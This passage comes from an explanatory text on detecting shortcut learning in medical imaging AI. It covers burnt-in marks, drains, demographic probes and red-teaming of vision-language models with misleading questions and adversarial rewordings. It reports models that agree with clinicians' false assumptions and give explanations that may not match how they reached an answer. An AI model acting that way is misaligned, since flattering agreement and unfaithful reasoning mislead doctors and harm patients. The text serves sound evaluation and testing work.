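| Trained with the marks | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Marks covered by black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Marks filled in from nearby pixels | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |

The original network did 11.4 points worse on unmarked images from the same database, but the marks may not account for the whole drop. Sonographers mark the images they intend to measure, and these tend to be the clearest. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, marked head images averaged 3.8 and unmarked ones 2.9. Filling in the marks before training recovered 8.2 of those points, and image quality could explain the remaining 3 or so.

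Black boxes recovered less, probably because their size and position still showed where the calipers had been. A plain box is therefore a poor mask for the tests above. None of the six methods clearly helped on the images from another country, which included scans from earlier in pregnancy and a different mix of other views. These differences may have mattered more than the missing marks.

Comparing the same images with and without marks avoids the problem of differences in image quality. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, trained a network to outline organs on ultrasound, then digitally removed the text and calipers from the test images. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with a doctor's outlines, the network's score fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the head view and from 76.3 to 71.8 for the cervix. It fell by two or three points for the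 thigh bone and abdomen. Traces left by the removal could explain part of the drop.

Lin and colleagues also had 110 screen recordings in which a sonographer froze the image and then added the marks, so each recording shows the same image with and without marks, without any digital erasing. The overlap between the network's outlines before and after the marks were added averaged 82 to 95, depending on the view. For a network trained on images without marks, the overlap was 95 to 98.5, so the marks can't have hidden much of the anatomy. This is strong evidence that the marks change the first network's output, though it doesn't show which outline was more accurate.

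### Predicting age, sex and race without any writing

A network can often infer a patient's sex and age from the rest of the image. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks on X-rays from patients with acute respiratory failure. The networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and whether a patient was above a certain age with an AUROC above 0.90.

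Race was more surprising, because radiologists can't identify it from a scan. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category rather than a biological one.

| Type of image | AUROC, same source | AUROC, other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.98 |
| Chest CT (whole scan) | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
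| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | not tested |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | not tested |

The mammogram figure comes from the published version of *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The earlier version gives values between 0.82 and 0.91 in different tables.

The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. For each candidate, they measured either how well it predicts race by itself or how well a network predicts race without it. An explanation that accounted for the result would have a high AUROC in the first column of figures and a low one in the second.

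| Possible explanation | AUROC from this alone | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.89–0.98 (within weight groups) |
| Breast density | 0.54 (0.61 with age) | not tested |
| Disease | 0.52–0.61 | 0.93–0.94 (X-rays with no finding) |
| Bone density | not tested | 0.94–0.96 (brightest pixels dimmed) |
| Any one ninth of the X-ray | 0.60–0.88 | 0.90–0.91 |

The last row is relevant to burnt-in text because blanking any one ninth of the X-ray made almost no difference, so the network didn't depend on a marker in one corner. The network scored 0.82 from the central ninth alone, where staff rarely put writing. Age and sex didn't explain the result either, since networks predicted race about equally well in every age group and in men and women.

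Degrading the images had less effect than one might expect. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for chest X-rays shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It also stayed high after a filter removed so much of the large-scale structure that the researchers couldn't tell the image was an X-ray. A 4 by 4 image shows very little anatomy, so some of the information may come from overall brightness, which depends on exposure as well as the patient's build.

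Banerjee and colleagues tested most of these explanations one at a time and acknowledge that several together might account for the result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* supports that possibility with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and the race predictions did not carry over well. The researchers attribute the race predictions to known differences between the patient groups. This doesn't refute the X-ray results, because hearts and chests may differ in how much they reveal about race.

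### Why encoding a trait doesn't prove that the diagnosis uses it

The researchers trained these networks to predict race, but a network trained to detect disease might ignore it. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues froze the weights of a disease network and replaced its final layer with one trained to predict race. The modified network reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. They concluded that disease models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

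The new layer is a linear probe. If *x* is the list of features just before the final step, the diagnosis and the probe each multiply the features by their own weights and add up the results:

disease score = *w* · *x* + *b*

trait score = *v* · *x* + *c*

Suppose there are only two features, one for fluid in the chest and one for chest shape. The probe puts all its weight on shape, *v* = (0, 3), and predicts sex well. The diagnosis ignores shape if its weights are *w* = (2, 0), but uses it if they are (2, 0.8). The probe's predictions are the same in both cases because they depend on the features and not on *w*. A successful probe shows that a trait is available to the final layer, which is what researchers mean by encoding.

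Glocker, Jones and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) that a successful probe can mean little. They fitted race probes to four versions of DenseNet-121 on the CheXpert X-rays.

| What the network had learnt before the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
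| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from one trained to detect disease. Its success on the disease network therefore can't show that the network learnt race in order to diagnose. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. If the probe fails, that is good evidence that the diagnosis doesn't use the trait, but if it succeeds, the diagnosis may or may not use it.

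They then tried three other checks on CheXpert and a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. They first checked whether there was a performance gap to explain. With one threshold for all patients, the CheXpert model wrongly gave a "no finding" result to about 23% of Black patients who had a finding, against a target of 20%. The difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates, but the model was still worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients.

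Next, they trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together. Its AUROC for disease was almost the same as the disease-only network's, which suggests that information about race and sex didn't help. The AUROC might also have stayed the same because the disease-only network was already using both, but then the race probe should have predicted race about as well as the combined network did, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.17 lower.

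Finally, Glocker and colleagues looked at the directions in which the 1,024 features varied most. The direction that best separated diseased from healthy patients didn't obviously separate them by race or sex. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the final layer can combine several directions. Statistical tests also found an association between race and the scores for effusion. Overall, they found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they couldn't rule out a weak effect or say what caused the remaining gap.

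A model can use a patient trait when that trait helps predict the diagnosis in its training data. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to diagnose heart failure on data in which patients over 63 were disproportionately likely to have it. On patients without that skew, its AUROC was only 0.66. They then trained a network to diagnose pneumonia on data without the skew, and retrained only its final layer on the skewed heart-failure data. The AUROC rose to 0.84.

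### Shortcut testing

A better test changes how strongly the network encodes a trait and checks whether the performance gap changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this for age and pleural effusion on the NIH X-rays:

1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age.
2. Train the network many times, varying how the age errors adjust the shared weights. Some settings push the network to encode age, while others push it to discard age.
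3. Freeze each trained network, fit an age probe, and record its average error in years. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
4. Measure how much the network's sensitivity and false alarm rate vary with age.
5. Check whether the networks that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps.

The researchers trained 125 networks on each version of the data, using 25 settings with five random starts each. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age for every patient gave an average error of 13.6 years, so the probes' errors could range roughly between those two values.

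For step 4, they fitted two curves to the share of patients flagged at each age, one for patients with effusion and one for those without. Their measure, *s*, is the average steepness of the two curves. Over a given number of years, the odds of a flag change by a factor of about:

e^(*s* × years)

With *s* = 0.0384, the odds of a flag change by 47% over ten years. The researchers call this a 47% disparity in performance, but the figure applies to the odds, not to sensitivity. If sensitivity were 80% at one age, the odds of a flag would be 4 to 1. Raising them by 47% gives 5.9 to 1, or a sensitivity of about 85%.

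Brown and colleagues checked whether the test could detect a shortcut by leaving out some patients to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. A negative correlation in the table means weaker age encoding went with a smaller gap, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce.

| Training data | Age difference, effusion or not | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
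| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Some of the networks trained on balanced and biased data encoded age equally well, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so an investigator looking only at the probes would have seen no difference. Among these networks, the average value of *s* was 0.0016 with balanced data and 0.0384 with biased data, so the gap was about 24 times as large with biased data.

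The test also showed that race affected the performance of models detecting an enlarged heart in CheXpert. Some of the models that encoded race less strongly had smaller performance gaps between racial groups and were just as accurate overall.

Brown and colleagues present acne as a counterexample. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied a lot with age. But changing how strongly it encoded age didn't significantly change this performance gap (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. However, the acne result is better described as inconclusive, because the correlation is almost the same as the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

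The p-values depend on how many networks the researchers train as well as how many patients they test, so a small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. Brown and colleagues say the method shows whether a shortcut is present in a training set-up, not how much harm it does. Pushing a network to discard age may also remove signs of disease that vary with age. The test needs training data with the trait recorded and many rounds of training, so it is a job for the developer. Because it examines newly trained networks, it doesn't directly test the one a hospital has installed.

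Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, also compared encoding with performance gaps, across many more models. Models with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps, and the correlations ranged from 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax to 0.82 for age and "no finding". This is compatible with Brown's result because Yang's correlations compare models trained on the same X-ray collection, where the link between trait and disease is fixed, while Brown's equally strong probes came from datasets in which that link differed. But Yang's models also differed in training method and settings, so the correlations alone can't show that encoding caused the gaps. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may encode a trait without using it. They also found that models with less encoding often had smaller gaps at new hospitals.

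### Probes at different depths: the MedCLIP study

Probes can also show where in a network information becomes available. In 2026, Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 blocks of layers and one at the end. The probes predicted disease, not demographics, and for each depth they plotted confidence, or how far the predicted probability was from 0.5. In earlier work with artificial shortcuts, a small object affected confidence in later layers than noise spread across the image did.

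For pneumothorax on the NIH images, the model's confidence stayed low until block 13, then rose. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence ended up higher for those with a drain. The researchers consider this a sign of a localised shortcut. But confidence also rose at block 13 for an enlarged heart, where they saw no sign of such a shortcut, so the rise may have more to do with how the network is built. Because confidence was measured as distance from 0.5, it also doesn't show whether the drain made the model more confident in a wrong answer or a right one.

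The study also shows how burnt-in text can complicate a test. In a Spanish collection, confidence in pneumothorax rose early, at block 3. The network might have been responding to noise from different scanners, or to an "R" marker on images from one manufacturer, whose test images included only four pneumothoraces. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the curves which explanation is right. Masking the marker would be a more direct test.

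The probes were also overconfident, giving probabilities that didn't match how often patients had the disease. This is a fault, but it doesn't identify a shortcut either, because the worst results came from the groups with the fewest cases.

### Comparing heat maps: OSCAR

A trait such as sex may affect many parts of an image in ways that people can't see, so looking at heat maps one by one is unlikely to reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares the heat maps of three models across a whole test set. The first is the model under investigation. The second is trained to make the same diagnosis, using data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. The third is trained to predict sex.

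The software divides every heat map into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the images. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranks can predict from the other two sets of ranks. The result is a partial correlation:

OSCAR score = correlation between what is left of the investigated model's ranks and what is left of the sex model's ranks

A high score means that the investigated model differs from the balanced one by favouring regions that are useful for predicting sex.

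Achara and colleagues built a strong shortcut based on patient sex into models that detect pleural effusion. Of the 5,000 training images with effusion, 4,975 were of women, and of the 5,000 without it, 4,975 were of men. The scores were 0.90 to 0.92 for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. They fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced.

Sex probes were much less informative for ResNet-50 than for the other type of network. For ResNet-50, their AUROC was 0.924 with biased training data and 0.909 with balanced data. For the other type, it fell from 0.877 to 0.758, so a probe does sometimes reflect a change in the training data. The researchers also removed the direction that encoded sex from the biased models' features. Classification performance didn't change, so an investigator who relied on that check would have missed the shortcut.

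OSCAR provides evidence that two models use similar parts of the image, but it doesn't show that sex changes the diagnosis. Its results also depend on the quality of the heat maps and on the images being roughly aligned. Its p-values may be too small because the calculation assumes that the regions are independent. For ResNet-50, the underlying heat map has only 49 positions, fewer than the number of regions, so neighbouring regions share information.

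The researchers tried to reduce reliance on the shortcut by giving less weight to the regions OSCAR had identified. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, but only from 26% to 30% on chest X-rays. With the other type of network, accuracy on chest X-rays fell slightly. They suggest that signs of sex are spread across the chest. If so, OSCAR may detect an X-ray model's reliance on sex without finding an area worth masking.

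### What the invented hospital can test

The hospital has only black-box access, so it can test for burnt-in text but can't fit a probe or retrain the model. Text recognition finds "L" and "ERECT" on the man's X-ray and nothing about his age or sex. Masking both markings moves the score from 0.08 to 0.09, and a blank patch leaves it at 0.08, so the burnt-in text doesn't explain the miss (all figures are illustrative).

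One neighbouring hospital's machine does print age and sex on its images. Swapping that text between men and women changes none of the model's decisions in a sample of 40 images, but it could still change as many as 7% of decisions across all such images.

The hospital compares the model's sensitivity in men and women using its 60 small pneumothoraces without a drain. The model flagged 14 of 40 in men and 7 of 20 in women, or 35% of each. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −26 to 26 points, so the hospital could have missed a large gap. Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the model uses sex, since drains explained part of such a gap in CheXpert. The hospital asks the developer for sensitivity by age and sex, and asks whether the developer has run shortcut testing.

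## Challenging models that read both images and text

The invented hospital's pneumothorax model receives an X-ray and returns a score. A vision-language model, such as those used in chatbots like ChatGPT, also receives text, such as a question and the patient's history, and replies in sentences. When it misreads a scan, the cause may be in the image or in the wording of the question or history. The model can also explain its answer, and the explanation may suggest a cause but doesn't prove it.

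The same input can produce different answers because these models usually choose each word partly at random. The investigator therefore runs every version of a case several times and counts how often each answer appears.

### Taking away part of the input

A partial-input test removes part of what the model receives. For a multiple-choice exam question, the investigator runs the model on the full input, then without the image, then with the answer options alone. If the model still answers correctly without the image, it doesn't need the image for that question. The options alone contain no information about the patient, so a score above chance means something about the options gives the answer away.

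The same test works on a single misread scan. Suppose the invented hospital tries a vision-language model on the man's X-ray. The doctor's note mentions earlier panic attacks, and the doctor asks, "Can I reassure him that this is another panic attack?" The model's answer is that the lungs look clear. The hospital then runs four versions of the case 20 times each (illustrative numbers).

| Input | Runs reporting a pneumothorax |
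|---|---|
| X-ray, note and the doctor's question | 3 of 20 |
| X-ray, note and a neutral question | 9 of 20 |
| X-ray and a neutral question | 17 of 20 |
| Note and a neutral question, no X-ray | 0 of 20 |

The model can detect this pneumothorax, but both the note and the question make the model less likely to report it. If the model had also reported it only 3 times in 20 when given the X-ray with a neutral question, the text wouldn't explain the miss, and the investigator would go back to testing the image.

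### How much of an exam score depends on the image

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran partial-input tests on 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images, from six medical collections. The table shows average accuracy for 13 openly downloadable models, counting a model twice if it ran both with and without extended reasoning. Guessing would score about 22%.

| Input | Average accuracy |
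|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Without the image, the models kept almost four-fifths of their advantage over guessing. The paper's overall averages don't match its results for individual models. The 13 open models it lists average about 52% with the full input, 46% without the image and 28% with only the answer options. The overall averages may come from a different mix of models and settings, but the image adds less than nine points in both sets of figures.

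A patient's history can legitimately point to the diagnosis, and a model that could answer from the text alone may still use the image when it has one. But a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read scans. Wang and colleagues call overinterpreting such scores "reasoning inflation".

They also trained a small language model to pick answers from the options alone. It scored 38% overall, and 58% on one collection where chance is 20%. It was trained on other questions from the same collections and was given the collection each question came from, so its score shows how much a model could learn from the options but doesn't measure how much ordinary models use them.

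### Repairing one clue at a time

A partial-input test can't show which feature of the options reveals the answer. To find out, Wang and colleagues made matched repairs, the text equivalent of counterfactual images. Each repair changes one suspected clue in a question but keeps the right answer and the medical content. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed the edits. The researchers then ran 17 models and settings on both versions of every question, 20 times each.

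| Suspected clue | Repair | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the right answer specifies something like a location or direction | Reword the options | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options contain words such as "always" or "only" | Soften or replace those words | 101 | −3.50 points |

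After the repairs, the models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the repairs had only made the questions harder, the extra errors should have spread across all the wrong options. In a reverse test using the options alone, shortening the right answer made the models choose it 6.79 points less often.

As a control, the researchers checked 21 questions from the reverse test whose text had stayed the same and found almost no change (−0.27 points). This rules out random variation between runs, but not an effect of rewording. A stricter control, similar to a sham edit of an image, would reword a wrong option without making it longer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have made some wrong options more plausible. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the repairs, judged 142 valid, and had minor concerns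 about the other eight.

The effect of option length on the overall score is probably small. The right answer was the single longest option in 1,664 questions, or 21.6%. Even if length mattered as much in all of them as in the 306 repaired ones, it would account for only about 1.4 points of overall accuracy. The effect also varied by model. Lengthening the wrong options lowered one small model's accuracy by 10.7 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.8, though the interval for GPT-5.4 included zero.

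### Arrows, visible text and devices

Many of the images carry an arrow, circle or box added to point out an abnormality. Wang and colleagues identified 856 questions in which such a mark led directly to the relevant finding but wasn't essential to the question. They erased the marks from a sample and kept 200 pairs of images that passed a quality check. Without the marks, accuracy fell by 3.75 points for one version of the Qwen3.5 model and 3.55 for GPT-5.4-mini, but only 0.05 for the full GPT-5.4.

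These drops don't necessarily reveal a fault, because an arrow helps a doctor too. But they mean the score overstates how well the model would do on a new scan, where nobody has drawn an arrow yet.

Writing in an image can give the answer away more directly, since these models can read it. The researchers found writing in the images of 4,122 questions. In 65 of them, it revealed or strongly suggested the answer. Only 15 of the 65 could be edited without spoiling the question, too few for a useful before-and-after test.

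Devices had to be judged case by case. A chest drain is legitimate evidence if the question asks what the tube is for, but it gives the answer away if only one option fits a patient who has already been treated. In the audit of 1,347 candidate questions, nine had a confirmed shortcut from a device or other treatment material, and another 48 were borderline. The researchers preferred to exclude the nine because erasing a device can alter the medical content of the image.

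They rank their evidence on a ladder, which prevents a count of suspicious features from passing as proof that models use them.

| Strength of evidence | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Software or a language model flags the clue | 955 devices or treatment materials in 13,940 images |
| Supported by partial input | Models can still answer with part of the input missing | 53.96% accuracy without the image |
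| Supported by repair | Changing the clue changes the answers | A 6.58-point drop after lengthening wrong options |
| Validated by experts | Specialists agree that the repair is medically sound and weakens the clue | Review of 150 repaired questions |

Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of 4,432 questions for a harder set, also called MedQA-MM, by filtering out or repairing questions with shortcuts. Accuracy on this set was 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with the options alone. Guessing would score 20% or more, so the removal of shortcuts can't fully explain these results. The selection probably favoured questions that models had answered wrongly without the image, and models not used in the selection may do better.

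Given the image, options and question text, the models scored 26.59% on this set, slightly less than the 28.47% they scored without the question text. A language model judged that the question text had overridden the image in 32 of 300 wrong answers. In a separate sample of 70 errors, experts attributed 29 to the question or its data. An investigator should therefore check the question before blaming the model.

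### Questions that assume a diagnosis

Doctors' questions often contain assumptions, as when someone asks about "the abscess" before anyone has found one. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, tested how such wording affected GPT-5.4 and their own model for brain scans, Neuro-VL. They randomly assigned a serious finding, such as an abscess or extensive bleeding, to each of 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal, then asked about that finding in three ways. The table shows how often the answer did not assert any significant disease.

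| Wording, with an abscess as the example | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| "any abscess" | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| "the abscess" | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| "the abscess on the left" | 97.3% | 51.4% |

Each model received the same scans every time, so the wording explains GPT-5.4's drop of 36 points.

Zhao and colleagues then used 246 MRI scans that showed either a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue damaged by a stroke). GPT-5.4's answer was compatible with the right diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the question named that diagnosis, but in 44.5% when it named the wrong one. Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%. Naming the wrong location lowered success from 100% to 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 100% to 91.5% for Neuro-VL.

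The 99.6% score is weak evidence of GPT-5.4's skill because the question supplied the answer. A model that always agreed with the user would score 100% when the question included the right diagnosis and 0% when it included the wrong one. A question that suggested no diagnosis would show how many of these scans GPT-5.4 could diagnose without help, and so how many errors the wrong diagnosis caused.

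Misleading information caused fewer errors when it was placed in the patient's history and followed by a neutral request. In this setup, GPT-5.4 avoided asserting disease on 73–89% of the normal scans, depending on the type of history. In one failure, a history of fever and neurological symptoms led it to describe a pus-like collection on a normal MRI.

Neuro-VL had an advantage in these tests. Its developers had noticed that an early version tended to agree with users' assumptions, so they trained it on questions paired with another patient's report and answers that corrected the false assumption. The results suggest that this training worked, at least for similar questions. They don't show how newer general-purpose models would do.

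### When a second image misleads the model

In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chest X-ray changes how a model describes a photograph of the same patient. They chose 40 diseases and found a real X-ray compatible with each. For each disease, they used an image generator to make two photographs of the same imaginary person. One showed an outward sign of the disease, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox, and the other showed something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne. Doctors checked the images.

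The researchers asked three recent models to describe each photograph, first alone and then with the X-ray. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared the descriptions with what the photographs showed. The table gives the share of photographs in which a model described a clinically significant abnormality that wasn't there.

| Model | Unrelated sign, photo alone | Unrelated sign, with X-ray | Disease sign, photo alone | Disease sign, with X-ray |
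|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 45% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% | 45% | 25% | 17.5% |

With the unrelated signs, adding the X-ray increased these errors in all three models. The increase was significant for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (p = 0.02 each, McNemar's test) but not for Gemini 4 Argon (p = 0.22). The published figures imply that, for each of the first two models, the X-ray introduced an error in nine of the 40 photographs and removed an error in one. For Gemini 4 Argon, they imply that it introduced an error in five and removed an error in one.

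The new errors tended to fit the disease that the X-ray suggested. GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish in one photograph. When the researchers added an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, the model described thickened, discoloured nails. Yellow nail syndrome can cause both the nail changes and the fluid.

When the photograph did show a sign of the disease, adding the X-ray reduced the share of photographs in which Claude Fable 5.1 missed significant abnormalities from 27.5% to 12.5%. The same influence could explain both results, since a model that describes whatever the X-ray leads it to expect will be right only when the images match.

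Adding a normal X-ray, or one showing an unrelated disease, would help separate the effect of the suggested diagnosis from that of adding any second image. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked the model to consider what both images together might suggest. The error rates don't apply to ordinary patients, since the researchers deliberately chose unrelated signs that resembled signs of disease. They also suggest adding doctors' judgements, because a language model did all the scoring.

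### What written reasoning can suggest

Many vision-language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, used this text to classify errors. In August 2025 they gave five models 50 difficult scans, each with a single clear diagnosis, and ran every model three times. Radiologists averaged 83% accuracy and trainees 45%. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, OpenAI o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%.

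Newer models have done better. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% on the same cases by November 2025. A later test, RadLE-C, has 200 cases and deducts points for confident wrong answers. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 on it, and the best of 16 models scored 758.

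Datta and colleagues divide the errors into perceptual errors, interpretation errors, and contradictions between the findings and the conclusion. They also list patterns that resemble human cognitive biases. The table gives some of their examples from GPT-5, with a test based on each.

| Error | What GPT-5 did | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | Didn't mention a bulge at the lower end of a ureter | Enlarge that area and ask again |
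| Invented finding | Described cysts in normal kidneys | Ask about the kidneys in other normal scans |
| Misinterpreted finding | Noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder | Describe the finding in words, without the image |
| Contradiction | Described overinflated lungs but called the X-ray normal | Supply the description alone and ask for a diagnosis |
| Effect of the instructions | Identified two abnormal connections between foot bones but named one | Ask for all diagnoses instead of one |

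In the third test, if the model still diagnoses a dislocated shoulder from an accurate written description, it is misinterpreting the findings. If it gives the right diagnosis, it may have misread some other part of the image.

### Why the explanation may not be the cause

Datta and colleagues describe these patterns as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. They suggest, for example, that GPT-5 often diagnosed pneumonia because its training data contained many such cases. The model's written reasoning can't confirm this, because it is also part of the output and may be a plausible explanation that had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

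The *Trick-or-Treat* errors show how a model's explanation can point to the wrong image as the source of a mistake. If a model given a photograph and an X-ray diagnoses chickenpox and cites crusted blisters in the photograph, its explanation suggests that it misread the skin. But if the same model describes ordinary spots when given the photograph alone, the X-ray changed the description.

Removing the arrows from the images in MedQA-MM showed that a model can mention a clue without depending on it. Two MedGemma models, which Google built for medical use, cited these marks in 41% of their explanations, but their average accuracy barely changed without them (+0.23 points). Three GPT-5.4 models cited the marks in only 19% of their explanations, but their accuracy fell by 1.18 points when the marks were removed.

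A model's explanation can describe evidence that doesn't exist. Early versions of Neuro-VL sometimes reported findings on types of scan they hadn't been given. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model to list the available scans first, but they caution that the model's written reasoning may still not reflect how it reaches an answer.

An investigator can test a model's reasoning by editing it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) introduces a method that changes a clinically meaningful detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body, and feeds the altered text back to the model. If the answer stays the same when it should change, it probably didn't depend on that detail. A changed answer may only mean that the model follows whatever text it receives, so the method also varies the stated source of the text. LLaVA-Med gave less weight to text labelled as its own,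 while MedGemma responded to the authority of the supposed source.

### Targeted tests and automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming looks for failures without starting from a suspected cause, unlike the tests so far. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes software agents that test language models for robustness, privacy, bias and false medical statements. The team tested 15 models, using only text.

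For one robustness test, the agents started with 100 text-only exam questions that each model had answered correctly. They could make six kinds of change:

- replace the right answer with "None of the options are correct"
- reverse the question, for example by asking which treatment is not the best
- add more wrong options
- insert irrelevant details
- add a misleading cue, such as an appeal to authority
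- make a vital sign or test result physically impossible

After each answer, the agents chose another change or combined several, for up to five rounds. About 94% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Even the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. On realistic open-ended cases, the agents used only the last three kinds of change and made the six best models fail more than 70% of the time.

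These failure rates are much higher than those in the targeted tests, partly because the agents needed to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of producing an error, at least one of five attempts would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). A rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that a model would misjudge 94% of patients.

The overall rate also doesn't identify a cause, because the agents can combine changes and choose each one based on earlier answers. Results for each kind of change are more useful. Reversing the question alone produced errors in 60% of cases, which suggests that the models have trouble with negation. To confirm that, an investigator would reverse a fixed set of questions and compare the results with those from rewordings that keep the original meaning.

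An agent testing the invented hospital's vision-language model might discover, even if no one suspected it, that the model can miss a pneumothorax when the note mentions panic attacks. But if the agent had also changed the doctor's question, the hospital would still have to vary the note and the question separately to find out how much each contributed.

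## Deciding whether the cause is established, and acting on it

The invented hospital has compared patients with and without drains, edited their X-rays and ruled out burnt-in text. It now has to decide whether it knows enough to name a cause. A strong causal claim about a model needs six things, each guarding against a different mistake. The hospital's figures are still illustrative.

| What the claim needs | Mistake it guards against | What the hospital has |
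|---|---|---|
| A prediction made beforehand | Fitting a story to the results | Predicted a gap of at least 30 points |
| An effect in the predicted direction | Taking chance for a pattern | A gap of 36 points (26 to 45) |
| No effect from a control | Measuring the model's reaction to editing | Sham edits changed sensitivity by under 2 points |
| Agreement between real and altered images | Missing some other difference between the patients | 50 points on real images of small pneumothoraces, 40 to 42 on edited ones |
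| Replication on new data | Relying on one unusual set of patients | Not yet |
| Fewer errors once the cause is removed | Blaming something real that explains few errors | Not yet |

The hospital edited the X-rays of the same patients it had compared, so both results could reflect something unusual about those patients. It asks a fourth hospital, which runs the same version of the model, to repeat the work. There the model flags 41 of 50 small pneumothoraces with a drain and 19 of 50 without, a difference of 44 percentage points (95% interval 27 to 61). Pasting drains into the 50 X-rays without one raises the number flagged from 19 to 36, while sham patches raise it to 20.

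Only the developer can supply the last item in the table, because it requires retraining the model. The hospital can act without waiting for it. Having a radiologist read emergency X-rays sooner is easy to reverse, so a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify it. Asking the developer to change a product that other hospitals use takes much more evidence.

### Ruling out the rival explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that untreated cases are harder to see. Matching on size removes much of that difference, but two pneumothoraces of the same width can still differ in how sharply the edge of the lung shows up. The edited X-rays largely rule this explanation out, because the model's output changes even though the lung is the same before and after the edit. Harder cases could still account for some of the 8 to 10 points that the edits leave unexplained. To check, the hospital could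 erase the drains, show both groups of X-rays to radiologists and see whether they miss more of the untreated cases.

Wrong labels could also produce a gap. If some of the 60 small "pneumothoraces" without a drain were really skin folds, the model was right not to flag them. But it flagged 21 of the 60, so about 35 of the 39 misses would have to be mislabelled for its sensitivity to match the 85% it reached on cases with drains. That is very unlikely when radiologists have checked the images.

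Features that occur together are harder to deal with, because nobody can list them all. Monitoring cables can't explain the effect of the edits, since the hospital added and erased only drains. But the model might still respond to any long bright line. If so, "it relies on chest drains" would be the wrong description, and retraining on chest drains alone might not help. To check, the hospital pastes feeding tubes into its 60 X-rays of patients without a pneumothorax. False alarms rise from 6 to 8, whereas pasting in chest drains raised them to 23, so the response is mostly specific to chest drains.

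### Explaining the pattern and explaining one patient

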